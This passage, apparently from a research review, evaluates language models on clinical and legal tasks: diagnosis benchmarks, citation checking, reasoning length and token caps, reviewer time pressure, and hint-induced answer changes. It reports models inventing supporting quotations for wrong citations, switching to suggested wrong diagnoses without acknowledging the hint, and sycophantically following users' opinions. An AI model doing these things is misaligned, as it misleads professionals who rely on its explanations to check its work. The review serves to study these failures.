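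| Name the diagnoses a doctor must not miss | 18 | Median 92% of them | No significant difference |
| Decide how to manage a patient | 5 | Median score 86% | 34% with usual resources, 41% with GPT-4 |
| Diagnose and give reasons | 6 | Median score 97% | 74% with usual resources, 76% with GPT-4; no significant difference |
| Estimate the probability of disease | 5 | Similar to GPT-4, closer to the reference values on one test | 553 practitioners, further from the reference values on that test |
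| Diagnose emergency patients at triage | 79 | 65.8% | 54.4% and 48.1% |
| Diagnose the same patients at admission | 79 | 79.7% | 75.9% and 68.4% |

The preprint overstates these results by claiming superhuman performance in every experiment. Two of the comparisons with physicians found no significant difference, including the one on six cases, which used physician scores from the trial by Goh and colleagues.

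Of these tasks, the write-ups come closest to testing written steps. Doctors graded them on a ten-point scale for how well they documented clinical reasoning, and the model's scores were almost perfect. Yet the model did not name significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses than doctors did, and in at least a quarter of the cases it listed no more than about 62% of them. A write-up can therefore be clear and well argued but still omit a life-threatening diagnosis.

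Williams (2026) concludes in *From Process to Evidence* that a lawyer can find such an omission only by redoing the model's work. That is too pessimistic where experts already have a list of what must not be left out. A doctor seeing a patient with chest pain can run through the handful of dangerous causes much faster than she could repeat the whole diagnosis.

The model's largest lead, on management decisions, may be a weaker measure of judgement than it seems. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd points out that the scoring adds up points across 22 items and deducts none for wrong or unnecessary tests. A model that lists everything can therefore outscore a doctor who orders only the two tests that matter. In a press release quoted in TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work*, Brodeur also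 warns that a model could name the right diagnosis and still suggest needless tests that expose the patient to harm. A reviewer who looks only at the leading diagnosis would miss this fault. The published lead over physicians with their usual resources was 48.4 percentage points, so excess length may not explain all of it.

The emergency cases are the most realistic, because they came from the unedited records of real patients. The model's lead over the doctors was greatest at triage, when the least information was available. In the published version, which has 76 cases, it gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases at triage, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two senior doctors, according to epocrates. But the doctors were also working from the text of the record. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating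 performance of a large language model*, notes that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions or manage patients in real time. The model was also still wrong for about a third of patients at triage, when doctors would have the fewest facts to check its written reasons against.

Another 2026 study, by Rao and colleagues, had less favourable results. According to M3 Global Research, the models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several were possible. A doctor can look for this in the steps, for instance by asking which finding ruled out the second most likely diagnosis.

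### Familiar cases with one change

A model might do well on published cases because those cases, or many like them, were in its training data. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing o1-preview's accuracy on cases published before and after its training cutoff. The model found the diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This makes it unlikely that the model simply reproduced answers from its training data, but new cases can still resemble the ones it was trained on.

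In 2025, Bedi and colleagues tested whether models were matching patterns by replacing the right option in medical exam questions with "none of the other answers". To answer correctly, a model had to reject every remaining diagnosis or treatment. Accuracy fell for all the models they tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, though it fell less for the reasoning models. People may also find such questions harder, so the fall does not prove that the models had been matching patterns.

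A Mount Sinai team made the same kind of change to well-known puzzles and ethical dilemmas, using models of about the same age. In the usual version of one dilemma, parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. The researchers stated that the parents had agreed, but some models still advised overriding a refusal. It is harder to attribute this error to an awkward question format, because the decisive fact was stated explicitly. Llama-3.1-8B made a similar error when it kept discussing acute mountain sickness after Xu and colleagues had changed the question to a chronic form.

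All of these models are old, so the tests don't show how often current ones make the same mistake. But the tests do show why o1's results on typical cases can't be assumed to hold for an atypical patient. Comparing the model's steps with the patient's record can expose the error even when the answer looks reasonable.

### Checking a citation

A citation is a claim that a source supports a statement. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models can check that claim when given the source. The test used real citations from US court opinions and lawyers' briefs. The model received the passage containing each citation and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. Verma left some citations unchanged, replaced the case in others, and in the hardest version changed only the page number within the same case.

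All 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of the citations to an unrelated case. They caught far fewer of the wrong pages.

| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Correct citations flagged, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | Correct citations flagged, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
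| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

On court opinions, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages and Claude Opus 4.6 the fewest, but GPT-4o also flagged a third of the correct citations as wrong. Claude was better at telling wrong citations from correct ones, with a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.4 compared with 0.7 for GPT-4o. Its low catch rate mostly reflects a higher threshold for flagging a citation.

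The models' explanations were often worse than their verdicts. For about two thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. One citation quoted a court's remark that statements must be analysed in context. Verma had changed the page number from 364 to 371, and page 371 discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it with a quotation that does not appear on that page. This explanation would give a lawyer more reason to trust the wrong verdict unless they opened the page, where they would see the problem almost at once.

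A simple text search could find many of these errors. Most of the altered citations came with a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted words were missing from the page. The assistant for debt cases used a similar check, discarding any extract that it could not find in the court file. When Verma instead told GPT-5 to check for the quoted words and for specific support, the model caught 68.8% of the wrong pages in opinions but also flagged 16.9% of the correct citations. Its sensitivity rose only from about 1.3 to 1.4, so the instruction mainly made it stricter.

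Some of the altered citations may not have been errors, because a neighbouring page of the same judgment sometimes supports the same point. Three legal analysts agreed with the intended labels for 84% to 88% of a small sample. The true catch rates could therefore be somewhat higher.

In practice, a checker must also find the source. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a benchmark of 1,300 short legal texts, most of them excerpts from real briefs with errors inserted. They tested models as agents that could search legal databases and the web over many steps before deciding. The table converts their results into numbers per 100 errors.

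| System | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct passages flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 58 | 42 | 100 | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84 | 16 | 122 | 40.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 63 | 37 | 20 | 76.1% |

The GPT-5 agent caught the most errors, but most of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, missed more than twice as many errors but raised about a sixth as many false alarms. A court clerk who can dismiss a false alarm in seconds might prefer the GPT-5 agent, while a lawyer who has to pay for a database search to check each flag might prefer Claude Code.

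False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags in ordinary work. About one citation in four in the benchmark was wrong, whereas a careful lawyer's brief would contain far fewer errors to catch but just as many correct citations that could be flagged by mistake. Some false alarms in the experiment were useful, however, because they revealed more than ten typing errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs, years before language models could have written them.

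The GPT-5 agent caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. This is partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers, and about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Gaps in the databases also cause false alarms. Of 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener, a free database, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. If a checker reports that a case does not exist, the lawyer needs to know which databases it searched.

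Lawyers may be learning to look for invented cases, the errors that machines already catch best. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had repeatedly encountered invented cases rated their own checking of citations at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. We can't tell from the survey whether the encounters caused the checking. A student who only confirms that a case exists will miss a real case cited for something that isn't in it.

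### When writing out the steps improves accuracy

A reviewer who does not intend to read a model's written steps still has a reason to ask for them if they make the answer more accurate, but whether they do may depend on the task. *To Reason or Not to* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that steps help with questions that need several inferences and add nothing when the model only has to recall a fact. The study had two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, decide for each medical question whether to write steps or answer directly, and compared this selective method with always writing steps.

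| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B, always steps | Qwen2.5-7B, selective | Text saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish health exams (244) | 66.0% | 71.7% | 19% |
| Indian medical exams (4,183) | 52.5% | 52.7% | 23% |
| US medical licensing exam (1,273) | 57.1% | 54.6% | 14% |
| Questions on research abstracts (500) | 73.2% | 72.8% | 47% |

Qwen wrote about half as much on the questions about research abstracts and lost only two correct answers, so many of its steps there seem to have been unnecessary. Each of these questions comes with the abstract that contains the evidence. On the US licensing exam, where many questions describe patients, selective answering lowered its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. This fits the idea that steps matter more when a model has to combine findings, but a difference that small could be due to chance. So could the gain of 14 questions on the Spanish exams.

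Llama's results are weak evidence of whether it can do without the steps, because it wrote nearly as much with the selective method as before. It cut its text by at most 8%, and on two of the four sets it wrote slightly more. Its accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points.

The experiment also lacks a condition in which the models always answered directly, so it can't show how much the steps contributed in total. Xu and colleagues included that comparison and found that small models did about as well on medical multiple-choice questions without steps as with them. When Zhan and colleagues prescribed the length of Qwen's steps, accuracy rose until the steps reached about 200 to 300 words and then declined.

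Reasoning helped much more with Verma's citations. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 caught 48.5% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 64.0% in briefs. At high reasoning effort, it caught 59.8% and 82.0%, and it wrongly flagged slightly fewer correct citations. The model had to compare a particular claim with a particular page, which it could not do from memory. It was also newer and much larger than Zhan's model, so the kind of task may not be the only reason for the difference.

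A doctor who asks a language model for the usual dose of a common drug has little reason to expect a more accurate answer if the model reasons step by step.

### Why the error rates cannot be ranked

ChatGPT running GPT-5.2 gave confident wrong verdicts in 6.7% of the Indian contract cases. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 draft legal documents, and 6.57% of the citations referred to cases that did not exist or did not match the name given. The first rate is per case and the second is per citation, so they can't be compared directly. If a brief contains 20 citations and each independently has a 6.57% chance of being wrong, about three briefs in four will contain at least one bad citation.

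Similar detection rates can also have different causes. GPT-5 caught 52.8% of the wrong page numbers in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues and 55.5% of those in Verma's court opinions. In the benchmark it had to find the page, and often no free source had it, whereas with the court opinions it had the page but misjudged it. Access to a commercial database could therefore raise the first rate but not the second.

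The choice of cases also affects measured error rates. Mishra and colleagues used textbook questions that can trick the reader, while Liu and colleagues put errors into half of their excerpts from briefs to balance the test. Neither choice reflects how often a lawyer meets such problems in her own files. Graders also differ, as the results for GPT-4-turbo show. In medicine, a scoring system that ignores unnecessary tests will favour longer answers.

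Williams reviewed the research on legal AI and found the same difficulty. In earlier studies, general-purpose models answered questions about case law wrongly 58% to 82% of the time, and commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. The studies used different questions and counted different failures, so these figures don't show that the specialist tools are about three times as safe. Williams adds that existing studies don't grade how serious the errors are or measure how likely a reviewer is to catch them. One missed authority that decides the case is worse for a lawyer than ten wrong page numbers that she can correct from the judgment.

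Comparisons within one study are safer because all the models get the same cases and the same grader. Verma's results support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4o on those citations, but they don't show which model would make fewer mistakes in drafting the brief.

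## What time pressure does to reviewers and to models

A reviewer who knows which errors to expect still needs time to look for them. A model can also be cut off before it reaches an answer, because developers often cap how much it may write. Researchers have studied hurried reviewers and interrupted models separately.

### How long the steps take to read

In the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4's advice averaged 63 words when it gave only a diagnosis and 189 words when it gave steps. The table converts these lengths into reading times, assuming 240 words a minute and about three words for every four tokens. Dense clinical or legal text may take longer to read. The last column compares each time with the roughly four minutes that research attorneys in Los Angeles spend on a request for default judgment.

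| Text | Length | Reading time | Share of a four-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 63 words | 16 seconds | 7% |
| Steps | 189 words | 47 seconds | 20% |
| Raw trace of 3,000 tokens | About 2,250 words | 9 minutes | 234% |
| Longer raw trace | 5,000 words | 21 minutes | 521% |

The steps add about 31 seconds to each case, or roughly half an hour over 60 cases. Many professionals could spare that time if the steps prevented a few mistakes. A raw trace is harder to fit in, because an attorney with four minutes could read only 960 words, even if she never opened the court file.

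Checking an explanation takes longer than reading it. If an explanation makes five claims and each takes 30 seconds to find in the record, checking them takes two and a half minutes, more than three times as long as reading them. A hurried reviewer can therefore read every step and still check almost nothing. The radiologists had no time limit, so their trial doesn't show whether steps would still help under time pressure.

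### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tested how a deadline changes experts' use of AI advice. Their 28 participants all worked in pathology, and just over half had more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, which pathologists do to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Two weeks later, they estimated again with an AI system's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The image blurred when three quarters of the time had gone, though participants could still submit a late answer.

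The system detected and counted cells, marked them on the image, and showed a typical example of each type. It wrote no reasoning, so the experiment is evidence about hurried experts but not about written steps.

The researchers measured how far each expert moved towards the advice:

- reliance = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ (|final estimate − advice| + |final estimate − first estimate|)

The vertical bars mean the size of a difference, whatever its direction. If a pathologist first says 30%, sees a prediction of 50% and settles on 40%, her reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. Her reliance would be 0 if she stayed at 30% and 1 if she adopted the prediction.

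Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. The rise was statistically significant (p = 0.005) in a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.01. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, reports a rise from 0.48 to 0.54 (two-tailed p = 0.017). The effect is small, however. At the original averages, the pathologist who starts at 30% and sees a prediction of 50% would settle on 39.8% without the countdown and 41% with it.

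Part of the rise may reflect ordinary variation rather than reliance, because people seldom give the same estimate twice. Suppose the pathologist ignores the prediction of 50% but happens to say 36% the second time. The formula gives her a reliance of 6 ÷ (14 + 6), or 0.3. A deadline that made estimates more erratic would raise the measure even if nobody paid more attention to the advice. A control group that estimated twice without AI would have shown how much of the movement was ordinary variation.

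A companion paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), counts the cases in which an expert was right alone but gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. Experts went from right to wrong in this way in 19 of 280 assisted estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The rate of about 7% understates the danger of a wrong prediction, because the 280 estimates include those where the prediction was right or the expert had already been wrong.

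In the overturned cases, the final estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors worse but no more frequent. The evidence that it made them worse is weak, because there were only 19 errors in each condition and they varied widely, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

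The experiment detected no overall harm from relying on the system in a hurry. With a ten-second countdown, the experts' average error was 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the system, which was also slightly lower than their error with unlimited time and no advice (13.6 points). Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the assisted round always came second. The experts' confidence was almost the same without the countdown (3.65 out of 5) as with it (3.63), so they could not have told from their confidence that they were relying on the system more.

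### Advice before or after a first answer

Reviewers can guard against anchoring by forming their own view before they see the model's, but this takes time. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues measured this tradeoff with 316 members of the public in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024). The participants solved puzzles in which they chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying rules on the screen. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. Each recommendation came with a short reason that participants could easily verify. Half of the participants saw a timer with a recommended limit of one minute per puzzle, but they could keep working after it ran out.

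Over-reliance in this study means repeating a recommendation that was wrong or inferior. An inferior medicine earned half a point towards accuracy.

| Assistance | Accuracy, untimed | Accuracy, timed | Seconds per puzzle, untimed | Seconds per puzzle, timed | Over-reliance, untimed | Over-reliance, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
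| Own answer first, then advice | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure significantly increased over-reliance when participants saw the advice first (p = 0.008). But timed participants were about equally accurate in either order, and those who saw the advice first finished each puzzle 14 seconds sooner. If all mistakes are equally serious, showing the advice first was therefore the better choice. A doctor who could miss a cancer by following one wrong recommendation might reasonably take the extra 14 seconds to reduce the risk of over-reliance.

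The extra time seemed to help some people much more than others. In an exploratory analysis of participants who received a mixture of formats under time pressure, those prone to over-reliance scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. A hospital could use the slower order only for difficult cases, if it could identify them in advance.

An earlier experiment by the same team had 159 participants alternate between timed and untimed blocks. Over-reliance was not significantly higher in the timed blocks, apparently because people kept working quickly after a timed block ended. If professionals behave similarly, those who rush in the morning may still check less carefully in the afternoon, even when they have more time.

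### Hurried readers of written explanations

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, came closer to testing written steps by including prose explanations. They asked 302 online workers, again not professionals, whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers answered, saw an AI verdict that was wrong for half of the reviews, and could then change their answers. One group also read explanations from ChatGPT, which had been told to justify a given verdict and could have justified the opposite one just as readily.

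All workers earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer, but those in the time-pressure condition had to answer within 30 seconds to get it. In another condition, workers also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer.

When workers saw ChatGPT's explanations, the time limit significantly reduced both the share of mistakes they corrected after right advice and the share of right answers they kept after wrong advice. This means they got worse at telling good advice from bad. If they had simply trusted the system more, they would also have accepted more of its right advice. They also rushed more than they had to, taking about 20 seconds per review compared with 30 in the other conditions.

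The threat of losing money made workers who read ChatGPT's explanations about 5% less likely to follow correct advice and about 8% less likely to reject wrong advice. A second statistical analysis supported the finding on wrong advice but found no clear effect on correct advice, so the evidence that pressure makes people follow correct advice less is weaker.

Time pressure can also make people ignore advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people usually relied less on the AI when they had less time to reconsider their answers. The effect of a deadline probably depends on whether it is quicker to ignore the advice or to follow it. People who have already answered can save time by keeping their answer, but copying the advice may be quicker for those who see it first.

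### A trial for professionals

No published trial appears to have varied the time limit while professionals reviewed a reasoning model's steps. The studies above suggest how to design one. Doctors or lawyers would answer each case alone, then see a reasoning model's answer in one of three forms: by itself, with an explanation of about 190 words, or with the full raw trace. Half of each group would have ample time, and the other half would have a third as long to finish the same set of cases. A single deadline for the whole set is closer to ordinary work than a countdown on every case. Participants would mark any step they thought was wrong, so that researchers could tell whether they had found an error or only guessed correctly.

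The researchers would record answers before and after people see the model's advice, as Chanda and colleagues did, to measure separately how often they accept right advice and resist wrong advice. In that study, physicians who had been wrong adopted right advice 77% of the time when it included a supporting citation and 34% when it didn't. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without one. An overall accuracy score could have hidden this drop in resistance behind the greater acceptance of right advice. Because answering first may protect people from anchoring, the trial should also include a group that sees the advice immediately.

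The trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose professionals follow 30% of wrong answers when they have time and 45% when they are rushed. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 160 reviews of wrong answers in each of the six main groups. If each participant reviews eight wrong answers, that means 120 professionals, and more in practice because one person's reviews tend to resemble each other. Showing that rushing increases the share of wrong answers followed by 15 points more with one format than with another would take about twice as many participants.

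### Models that stop before they answer

A cap on reasoning limits cost and delay, but it can also leave a model without an answer. Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MamaReason* with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model that they had adapted for maternal and child health. They tested two versions on the 434 written cases in MamaBench, which form 217 pairs, and limited output to 3,000 tokens. One version had learned from examples of clinical reasoning. The other had the same training, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded the content of its answers.

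Each version gave no usable answer in about 22% of cases, nearly always because it reached the limit while still reasoning. The researchers then had the model continue and told it to end its reasoning and state a diagnosis. Separately, they searched the unfinished text for the last diagnosis the model had explicitly chosen. The table shows how many pairs had both diagnoses right under each method, counting a missing answer as wrong.

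| Method | Trained on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | 113 (52.1%) | 116 (53.5%) |
| Reason up to the limit | 95 (43.8%) | 98 (45.2%) |
| Reason, then take the last stated diagnosis if there is no answer | 123 (56.7%) | 129 (59.4%) |
| Reason, then continue to an answer if there is none | 132 (60.8%) | 138 (63.6%) |

The limit made reasoning a disadvantage instead of an advantage, but not because the model reasoned badly. The unfinished text already contained a diagnosis in 75 of 94 failures after reinforcement learning and 75 of 93 before it. When the model continued, it gave the same diagnosis in 67 of the 75 cases after reinforcement learning and 58 of the 75 before it.

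In the remaining cases, some changes improved the answer and others made it worse. In one case, the model had settled on juvenile arthritis but correctly switched to osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. In another, it had diagnosed heavy bleeding after childbirth due to a clotting disorder, but its final answer mentioned only the bleeding. A doctor who saw only that answer would have missed the cause, which directly affects treatment.

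A diagnosis from an interrupted trace also deserves more suspicion than one the model reached in time. After reinforcement learning, 285 of the 340 answers the model finished within the limit were right (84%), compared with 41 of the 75 diagnoses found in unfinished text (55%). Continuing produced right answers in only 54 of the 94 failures (57%). The unfinished cases were probably harder. A commercial product could supply the final answer in the same way without warning the doctor that the model had hit its limit.

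Raising the token limit might not help much. Only eight more cases reached an answer between 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. In a separate run with a longer limit, 204 traces had no answer at 3,000 tokens, and only 17 of them reached one by 4,096. The model often seemed to be repeating itself. Near the end of the text, it explicitly chose the same diagnosis at least twice in 35 of the 75 failures that contained a stated diagnosis, but in only 15 of the 340 successful cases.

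Adewuyi and colleagues therefore tested stopping at the second such choice. This would have removed 24% of the text, but the number of correct pairs fell from 129 to 122, because some of the later reasoning had corrected a mistake. All these results come from one model family and one benchmark, and an automated evaluator judged the diagnoses. Longer reasoning may help more on other tasks, as it did for GPT-5.4 in citation checking.

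### Telling a model that time is short

Mentioning urgency in a question may also change what the model includes, even though it doesn't shorten the time the model has to compute. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) uses deadlines to try to provoke unsafe medical advice. In one example, a patient with a cold asks about antibiotics because the pharmacy closes in five minutes. In another, a patient has two minutes to enter a diagnosis on an insurance form. The danger in both is that the model leaves out a caution or a question it would otherwise have included.

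Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, compared long and short medical appointments using a survey that 137 US primary care physicians had answered in 2017. Seven models, mostly small ones from 2025, each answered it as 137 simulated physicians. The survey asked which preventive services, such as cancer screening or advice on diet, the physicians would discuss with two invented patients. One appointment lasted 40 minutes, and the other left five minutes for prevention.

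When appointments were limited to five minutes, the median number of services likely to come up, across the models and the real physicians, fell from 11.5 to 4 for one patient and from 9 to 4 for the other. Covering fewer topics is sensible in that time, and the remaining services offered more years of life on average. But the models cut some valuable advice too readily. Lifestyle topics such as diet and exercise were a priority for 38% of the real physicians, compared with about 9% of the simulated ones.

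Answers also became less consistent. For the first patient, the typical spread in ratings of a service rose from 0.40 to 0.55 points on a five-point scale among the simulated physicians, and from 0.77 to 1.39 among the real ones. The simulated physicians could be expected to agree more closely, because all those in a group came from the same model.

The team also asked the models to revise the physicians' average ratings. When the prompt stated the appointment's length, the revisions typically raised the expected benefit per chosen service for long appointments (by 0.08 years of life for one patient and 0.24 for the other) and lowered it for short ones (by 0.23 and 0.04 years, respectively).

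## How the wording of a question changes answers and steps

Framing is a change in how a question is presented that should not change the correct answer. It could be a suggested answer, a colleague's opinion, which side the client is on, the order of the options or an irrelevant detail. A doctor who types "I suspect pneumonia" and a lawyer who begins "I act for the buyer" have both framed the question, probably without meaning to. The length of an appointment is not framing, because it can rightly change the best advice.

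### Suggesting a wrong diagnosis

Afolabi and colleagues, who blanked out facts that models had quoted, also ran a hint test on the same three closed models from 2025. Each model answered 100 medical exam questions without a hint, then with a line stating that the right option was correct, then with a line stating that a wrong option was. The model wrote two to four sentences of reasoning before each answer. The table shows the results for the wrong hint.

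| Model | Right without a hint | Right with the wrong hint | Chose the suggested answer (adherence) | Changed its answer (flip rate) | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 72% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 77% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 82% | 0% |

Adherence overstates the hint's influence because it includes cases where the model would have chosen that answer anyway. With correct hints, the models chose the suggested answer 99% to 100% of the time but changed their answers in only 9% to 14% of cases (the flip rate), because they already had most of the questions right. With wrong hints, the two measures differ by only two or three points, since the models seldom chose that wrong option on their own. The flip rate is also inexact because some changes may be random, as in the team's removal test.

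Claude followed the wrong hint about as often when its explanation mentioned the hint (41 of 51 cases) as when it did not (39 of 49). When the hint was correct, Claude never mentioned it. The true rates of mentioning the hint may be slightly higher, because the researchers searched for set phrases containing the word "hint" and would have missed subtler acknowledgements.

The hint was also blunter than most remarks in real work, because it stated the correct answer as a fact. A model trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat that as information. A doctor who has examined the patient may also know something the written case leaves out, so it can be sensible to defer somewhat to her opinion. Readers therefore can't apply the 72% to 82% flip rates to a doctor who only mentions a suspicion.

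Even so, a model's agreement may be weak evidence that a doctor is right once she has told it what she thinks. Suppose her suspicion is right in 80 of 100 cases and the model reacts as Claude did in the experiment. It agrees with her in all 80 of those cases and in 16 of the 20 where she is wrong. When it agrees, she is right 83% of the time (80 of 96), barely more than the 80% before she asked.

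Now suppose she asks without mentioning her suspicion, and the model is right 89% of the time. It agrees with her in about 71 of the 80 cases where she is right. In the other 20, it makes about two mistakes, and at worst both match hers. Even then, she is right in about 97% of the cases where the model agrees with her. This assumes that the model does as well on the cases she gets wrong as on the rest. If the same cases are hard for both of them, the benefit is smaller.

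A model's disagreement is informative even when the doctor has already told it her diagnosis, and it gives her good reason to recheck that diagnosis. In the experiment, Claude and ChatGPT never rejected a correct suggestion, and Gemini did so once.

### Moving the right option

The order of the options had much less effect. Afolabi and colleagues showed each model three example questions whose correct answer was always option B, then asked a new question. When the correct answer to the new question was not B, the models chose B in only one or two cases out of 100, and none of their explanations mentioned the position of an answer. Much older models had often followed such a pattern in Turpin's experiment.

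| Model | Ordinary examples | Examples all B, right answer also B | Examples all B, right answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 80% | 97% |

Gemini was, unexpectedly, 17 points less accurate when the pattern pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to a wrong one, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini may have avoided B after it appeared three times, or reordering the options may have affected it in some other way. The models did not follow the pattern in this experiment, but order may still matter.

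### Seven kinds of hint

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, tested a wider range of hints on 1,804 multiple-choice medical questions. The seven models included GPT-4o, o4-mini and several open-weight models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, all of which are now old. Each question appeared once without a hint and 14 times with one, because each of the seven kinds of hint pointed to two different options in turn:

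- a clinical guideline that seems to favour an option
- a user's suggestion
- highlighting or formatting that makes an option stand out
- a doubtful source
- structured data that implies an answer
- scoring instructions that favour an option
- a reference to the model's own earlier answer

The benchmark measures accuracy without hints, resistance (how rarely the model switches to the answer a hint suggests) and acknowledgement. The printed formula for acknowledgement divides by the number of hinted questions, so a model that never followed a hint would score zero. The reported results make sense only if the researchers divided by the number of answers that switched to the suggested one, as in other hint tests.

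Hints changed the answers of GPT-4o and o4-mini about 10 percentage points less often than those of the open-weight models. But GPT-4o acknowledged only 20% to 30% of the hints that changed its answer, while QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, acknowledged up to 84%. The researchers could not score o4-mini on this measure because it often gave no reasoning. A hospital choosing between GPT-4o and QwQ-32B would therefore have to weigh GPT-4o's fewer changed answers against the better chance of noticing such changes with QwQ-32B.

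The results also varied by type of hint. References to an earlier answer seldom changed the models' answers, but when they did, the models rarely mentioned them. On average, the models acknowledged these hints and structured-data hints less than 10% of the time. Guideline hints had little effect on either measure.

Ji and colleagues combine resistance and acknowledgement into a safety score and report a "universal trade-off" between safety and accuracy. The evidence for this trade-off is weak. The correlation was −0.53 across seven models, and one at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in five. The models' accuracy also varied little, from 78.2% to 82.8%. The benchmark is named after the diagonal line on which safety equals accuracy, and QwQ-32B came closest to that line. But a model that scored 40% on both would lie exactly on it, so being close to the line doesn't show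 that a model is safe or accurate.

On the 500 questions taken from an existing exam benchmark, which mostly test recall, resistance and acknowledgement were also negatively correlated (−0.72), meaning that models that resisted hints more tended to acknowledge them less. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models more easily swayed by hints are also less open about them, which is the opposite of what the correlation shows. On the researchers' own questions, which required more reasoning, there was almost no correlation.

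Later work has studied how the wording of a user's opinion affects a model's answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reviews research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to follow a user's view at the expense of accuracy. In one study it describes, first-person opinions ("I think") swayed models more than opinions attributed to someone else, and the user's claimed expertise made no difference. If this holds for medical questions, a doctor would sway the model less by writing "one possibility is pneumonia" than "I think this is pneumonia", and least by leaving the diagnosis out.

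*SWAY* (2026) nudged six models towards a position and then away from it, on moral dilemmas, choices between answers and open debates. The models mostly agreed more with a position when nudged towards it, but on the debates Claude Haiku leaned slightly against the nudge. These were not professional tasks, but the exception matters to anyone checking for bias because a model can also overcorrect.

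### The same legal question, asked 20 times

If a model gives a different answer after a lawyer rewords her question, the new wording may not be the cause. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured how often answers change when the wording stays the same. They took 500 US federal appeals on which the judges had disagreed and used OpenAI's o1 to change the names and summarize the facts and each side's best arguments. They then asked three models, all now old, which party should win. Each model answered every question 20 times, with settings chosen to minimize randomness.

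| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
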